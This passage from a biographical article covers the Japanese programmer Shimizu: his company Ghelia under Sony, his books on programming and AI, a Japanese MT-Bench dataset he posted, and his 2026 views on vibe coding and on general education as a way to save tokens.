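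Sony also changed how Shimizu worked. Saito clearly defined each manager's responsibilities and wanted a company that could grow without depending on exceptional individuals. Shimizu could no longer decide everything, and felt he had about 90% less to do. Saito recalled that it took Shimizu a long time to accept that even he could not give orders outside his own area. Saito kept telling him that the organization would collapse if it let people overstep their authority.

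Both sides had to adjust. A hardware prototype at Sony could cost 1 to 2 billion yen, so its managers were used to approving things slowly, while software developers preferred to build something quickly and fix it later. Ghelia dealt with this partly by bringing over more Sony employees who had developed software.

This directly addressed the limit Shimizu had found at UEI. Ghelia eventually had about 70 employees, according to an undated count by Findy, well above the 20 he thought he could manage. But it worked by taking most decisions away from him, and he had built his earlier career on being free to make what he liked.

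### After Shimizu's time as chief executive

Shimizu was still Ghelia's president and chief executive in late 2020. By the second half of 2026, DeveloperZine, a Japanese site for software developers, was calling him the company's "founder", and it used the same title in a second article. He must have given up the top job in between, but the exact date and reason are unclear. His smaller role may have contributed, although he didn't sound bitter about it in 2020. He has since gone on to other ventures.

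It is also unclear whether UEI later closed, merged with another company or carried on under someone other than Shimizu. He was its president in April 2017, and Sony CSL announced at Ghelia's founding that he would step down within the fiscal year to concentrate on the new company. In 2020, Washio described him as UEI's former president. Some of UEI's code, including deel, is now in Ghelia's GitHub account, so Ghelia seems to have inherited at least part of its software.

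Ghelia continued after Shimizu stopped running it. Sony CSL still featured the company on a web page updated in or after June 2024. According to Findy's profile, Ghelia has an address in Tokyo's Taito ward and plans, develops and maintains AI software, as well as advising clients on it. Its engineers use the deep learning frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow, along with tools for making websites and phone apps. The profile also repeats the company's founding goal of building a platform that would let anyone use deep learning.

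## Books, commentary and work in 2026

Shimizu started writing books for people who had never programmed while he was still running UEI. The profile accompanying Washio's interview lists three main works, first published between 2014 and 2016.

### From programming to AI

Chuokoron-Shinsha published Shimizu's *教養としてのプログラミング講座* ("A Course in Programming as General Education") in 2014. The first word of the title, *kyōyō*, means the broad learning that Japanese people expect of an educated adult in any job. People usually associate it with history, literature or philosophy, and Shimizu wanted to add programming. An expanded edition was out by late 2020, the year programming became compulsory in Japanese elementary schools.

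The title is slightly at odds with his prediction, made while promoting enchant.js, that programs would keep getting shorter until anyone could write them. If that happened, beginners would have less to study. One possible answer is that someone still has to work out what the computer should do, and in what order, however short the program is. That skill is useful even to people who never write code, such as a manager writing instructions for a new employee.

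Shobunsha published his memoir, *プログラミングバカ一代* (*Puroguramingu baka ichidai*, roughly "A Life Mad About Programming"), in 2015. *Baka* means "fool", and the title plays on *Karate baka ichidai*, a 1970s manga about a man who devotes his life to karate. The memoir came out two years before Ghelia, probably before Shimizu had concluded that he couldn't manage a large company.

Kadokawa published the third book, *よくわかる人工知能* (*Yoku wakaru jinkō chinō*, "Understanding AI"), in 2016. In its subtitle, Shimizu promised readers the secrets of deep learning that only people at the cutting edge knew. The timing was good, because Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol that March. Shimizu had once wanted UEI to act as a "translator" of university research, and in this book he did that work himself.

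He also published an article on nippon.com on April 12, 2017. The site's author profile describes him as an expert in AI and deep learning, and of the three books it names only the one on AI. His experience then was mostly in building applications and tools, such as deel, using methods that others had invented. That is a good background for explaining AI to the public, but it differs from a researcher's expertise. He wrote more informally on his blog, as shi3z.

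By late 2020, Shimizu was a visiting researcher in Jun Rekimoto's laboratory at the University of Tokyo. Rekimoto, who also worked at Sony CSL, studies how people interact with computers. In the 1990s he built an early augmented reality system and Pick-and-Drop, a technique that let a user pick up a file from one screen with a pen and put it down on another. Shimizu had similar interests. He had wanted to bring augmented reality to the public and had built a tablet around a pen. His visiting post was not a professorship, and it doesn't show how much research he did there.

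### Judgment and profit

Shimizu told Washio in 2020 that AI was at about the stage the internet had reached when he entered university. He had no doubt that AI could change the world, because he saw a capacity for judgment in programs that win at Go.

Shimizu argued that humans had always made the final decision, in business and everywhere else, because they were the only intelligent beings available, and that AI could now take over some of those decisions. This is a larger claim than saying that AI saves labor, because a machine that decides what a company should do next takes over part of the job of whoever assigns tasks such as sorting photographs.

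The argument has held up better for small decisions than his example of company management might suggest. When an AI model writes a program from a short request, it has to choose how to store the data, divide up the code and handle errors, which programmers used to decide themselves. But the Go comparison leaves out the choice of goal. The rules of Go define winning, whereas a company has to decide whether it wants higher profits this year, more customers or a safer product, and it can't settle that from its accounts.

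In his own business, Shimizu's goal was the client's profit. He said Ghelia took only projects likely to keep producing value for the client or its industry, not everything a client would pay for. Some competitors stopped at a proof of concept, a trial showing that an idea could work, which earned them revenue quickly but didn't necessarily make the client any money. For the tutoring company Try, he reasoned that raising pupils' grades efficiently could attract new members and perhaps let the company charge higher monthly fees.

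This was partly a sales pitch, since he was speaking as Ghelia's chief executive on an investor's website. It was still a sensible test for an AI project, because a client that earns more has a reason to keep paying. It is less reassuring for pupils, whose parents might prefer better grades without the higher fees.

Ryohei Minami of Globis said the industry was short of people who could put AI to use, which took both technical knowledge and a deep understanding of the client's business. By 2026 Shimizu was describing a world where the technical knowledge had become much easier to get.

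### A Japanese test for language models

Shimizu also did some work on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Around October 2023, he posted *MTbenchJapanese* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the name shi3z. Its title refers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 English test questions that American researchers had released that year. The model being tested answers each question, then a follow-up that depends on its first answer, such as a request to rewrite it in another style. A strong model then usually grades the answers from 1 to 10.

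A Japanese version is useful because a model that writes well in English may do worse in Japanese. Some of the questions can't be translated word for word. For example, in one the model has to correct an English paragraph full of grammatical mistakes, so the translator has to come up with suitable mistakes in Japanese.

The main file is 57.9 kilobytes, and a second version is slightly larger. If the main file covers all 80 questions, each takes up about 720 bytes, or roughly 240 Japanese characters, which is plausible for two short prompts. Shimizu released the data under the MIT license, as UEI had done with enchant.js.

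This was a small contribution. The dataset had one contributor and four "likes" by May 2024, and test questions take far fewer resources to make than a language model. But it shows that he was still doing hands-on technical work in his late forties, near the end of his time as Ghelia's chief executive or after it.

### Vibe coding and the 30-minute spreadsheet

In October 2026, DeveloperZine published two articles drawn from an interview Shimizu gave to AIdiver, a Japanese publication about AI. The site presented him as an engineer and manager who had watched AI change programming. It is unclear which company, if any, he was running by then.

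The first article starts from vibe coding, a term from February 2025. Vibe coders describe the software they want, let an AI model write it, try the result and ask for changes. In *Ask a Techspert*, an explainer on Google's blog, McHugh-Johnson (2025) presented it as a way for just about anyone to make websites and apps with a little know-how. Shimizu had predicted something similar in 2011, but he expected people to write very short programs themselves.

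Professionals had more mixed feelings. A few weeks after the term appeared, the programmer Simon Willison argued that not all programming with AI counts as vibe coding. The usual distinction is that a vibe coder accepts code without really reading it, while a professional takes responsibility for how it works. By May 2026, Willison had found that the two were starting to merge in his own work, a realization he called "disturbing" in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (Willison, 2026).

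DeveloperZine illustrated how far AI had come with a clone of a spreadsheet program, written in 30 minutes. The time is believable for late 2026, but "clone" can mean many things. The core of a spreadsheet is a grid of cells, some with formulas that refer to other cells. When a user changes a number, the program has to find all the formulas that depend on it and recalculate them in the right order. AI can write that quickly. Microsoft Excel also has hundreds of functions and must correctly open decades of old files, and reproducing all of that would be a far bigger job.

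### Why education might save tokens

The article's headline is Shimizu's claim that *kyōyō* (general education) is a technique for reducing tokens, and he recommends it to programmers. In his 2014 book, which also had the word in its title, he recommended programming to generally educated people.

A language model divides text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In *LLMの基礎の基礎をなんとなく理解できるアプリを作ってみた* ("I Made an App That Gives You a Rough Idea of the Very Basics of LLMs"), qzuryu (2026) describes a teaching app that lets students watch a simplified version of this process. After the Japanese for "today the weather is", the app offers "good" at 55%, "bad" at 20% and "good, and" at 12%. Clicking the third option changes how the sentence continues. The app also shows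 that a Japanese sentence and an English one with nearly the same meaning can split into different numbers of tokens.

AI companies usually charge by the token, both for what the model reads and for what it writes, so misunderstandings cost money. Suppose each round of a conversation adds 10,000 tokens and the model rereads everything so far. A job that is right on the first attempt uses 10,000 tokens, while one that takes five attempts uses 10,000 + 20,000 + 30,000 + 40,000 + 50,000, or 150,000. Many companies discount text the model has already processed, so the bill rises less steeply, but five attempts still cost much more than one.

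Shimizu probably reasons that an educated engineer can ask for the right thing sooner. Someone building the spreadsheet who knows the term "dependency graph" (a map of which cells rely on which others) can ask for one at the start. Without that term, they might spend several rounds complaining that some totals are out of date. Likewise, an engineer who understands double-entry bookkeeping needs fewer attempts to get usable accounting software.

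Both examples support the claim but narrow it. Knowledge of the subject at hand saves the most tokens, and an engineer can't predict which subject the next job will involve. That is a fair argument for learning widely. But an engineer can also ask the model what bookkeepers normally need, which takes only a few hundred tokens. Education then helps mainly by making the engineer aware that there is something to ask.

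### Kindness or fundamentals

The second article, *AI時代に求められるエンジニアは「誰かのために何かを思いつける人」* ("The Engineers the AI Era Needs Are People Who Can Think of Something for Someone"), is about what is left for engineers to do while they wait for AI to finish writing the code. Writing programs used to be most of their job. Shimizu's answer is "being human", by which he means psychology, general culture and the kindness of someone who picks up an empty can when nobody is looking.

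Kindness becomes a professional qualification if, as Shimizu says, programs now take little effort to make. If anyone can have a program made in half an hour, the hard part is noticing that somebody needs one. An engineer who sees a colleague copying the same figures by hand every Friday, and cares enough to help, will come up with a useful program that nobody had asked for. The example of the can illustrates a similar point about work that no manager checks.

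In 2020 Shimizu expected AI to take over decisions that only people had made, but he now leaves it to people to decide what is worth making and for whom. The two views are compatible if AI is better than people at reaching goals but worse at choosing them. His case is weaker if AI also becomes good at noticing what people need, as the phone he imagined around 2008 was meant to do by suggesting what its owner should do next.

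Yoshinori Takesako gave a more conventional answer in a September 2026 interview with DeveloperZine. Takesako is a professor at Kamiyama Marugoto, a technical college, and has also worked on the Mitou program and at the company Recruit. The site described companies competing for experienced engineers who could lead a team, while some were hiring fewer new graduates, who are expensive to train. Takesako emphasized fundamentals and the ability not to be satisfied with AI's first output.

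Further requests are worthwhile if the first output is wrong, even though they use more tokens and so seem to go against Shimizu's advice. For example, a user might make spreadsheet cell A1 depend on B1 and B1 depend on A1, which could cause a badly written spreadsheet clone to recalculate forever. A kind and widely read person might never think to test for this, but someone who has studied how programs work probably would, and could tell the AI exactly what to fix.

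Takesako's advice is therefore the better starting point for training beginners, because they need to be able to tell whether the AI has done what they asked. By 2026 Shimizu had been programming for decades and already knew the fundamentals, which may be why he could treat writing code as the least important part of the job.
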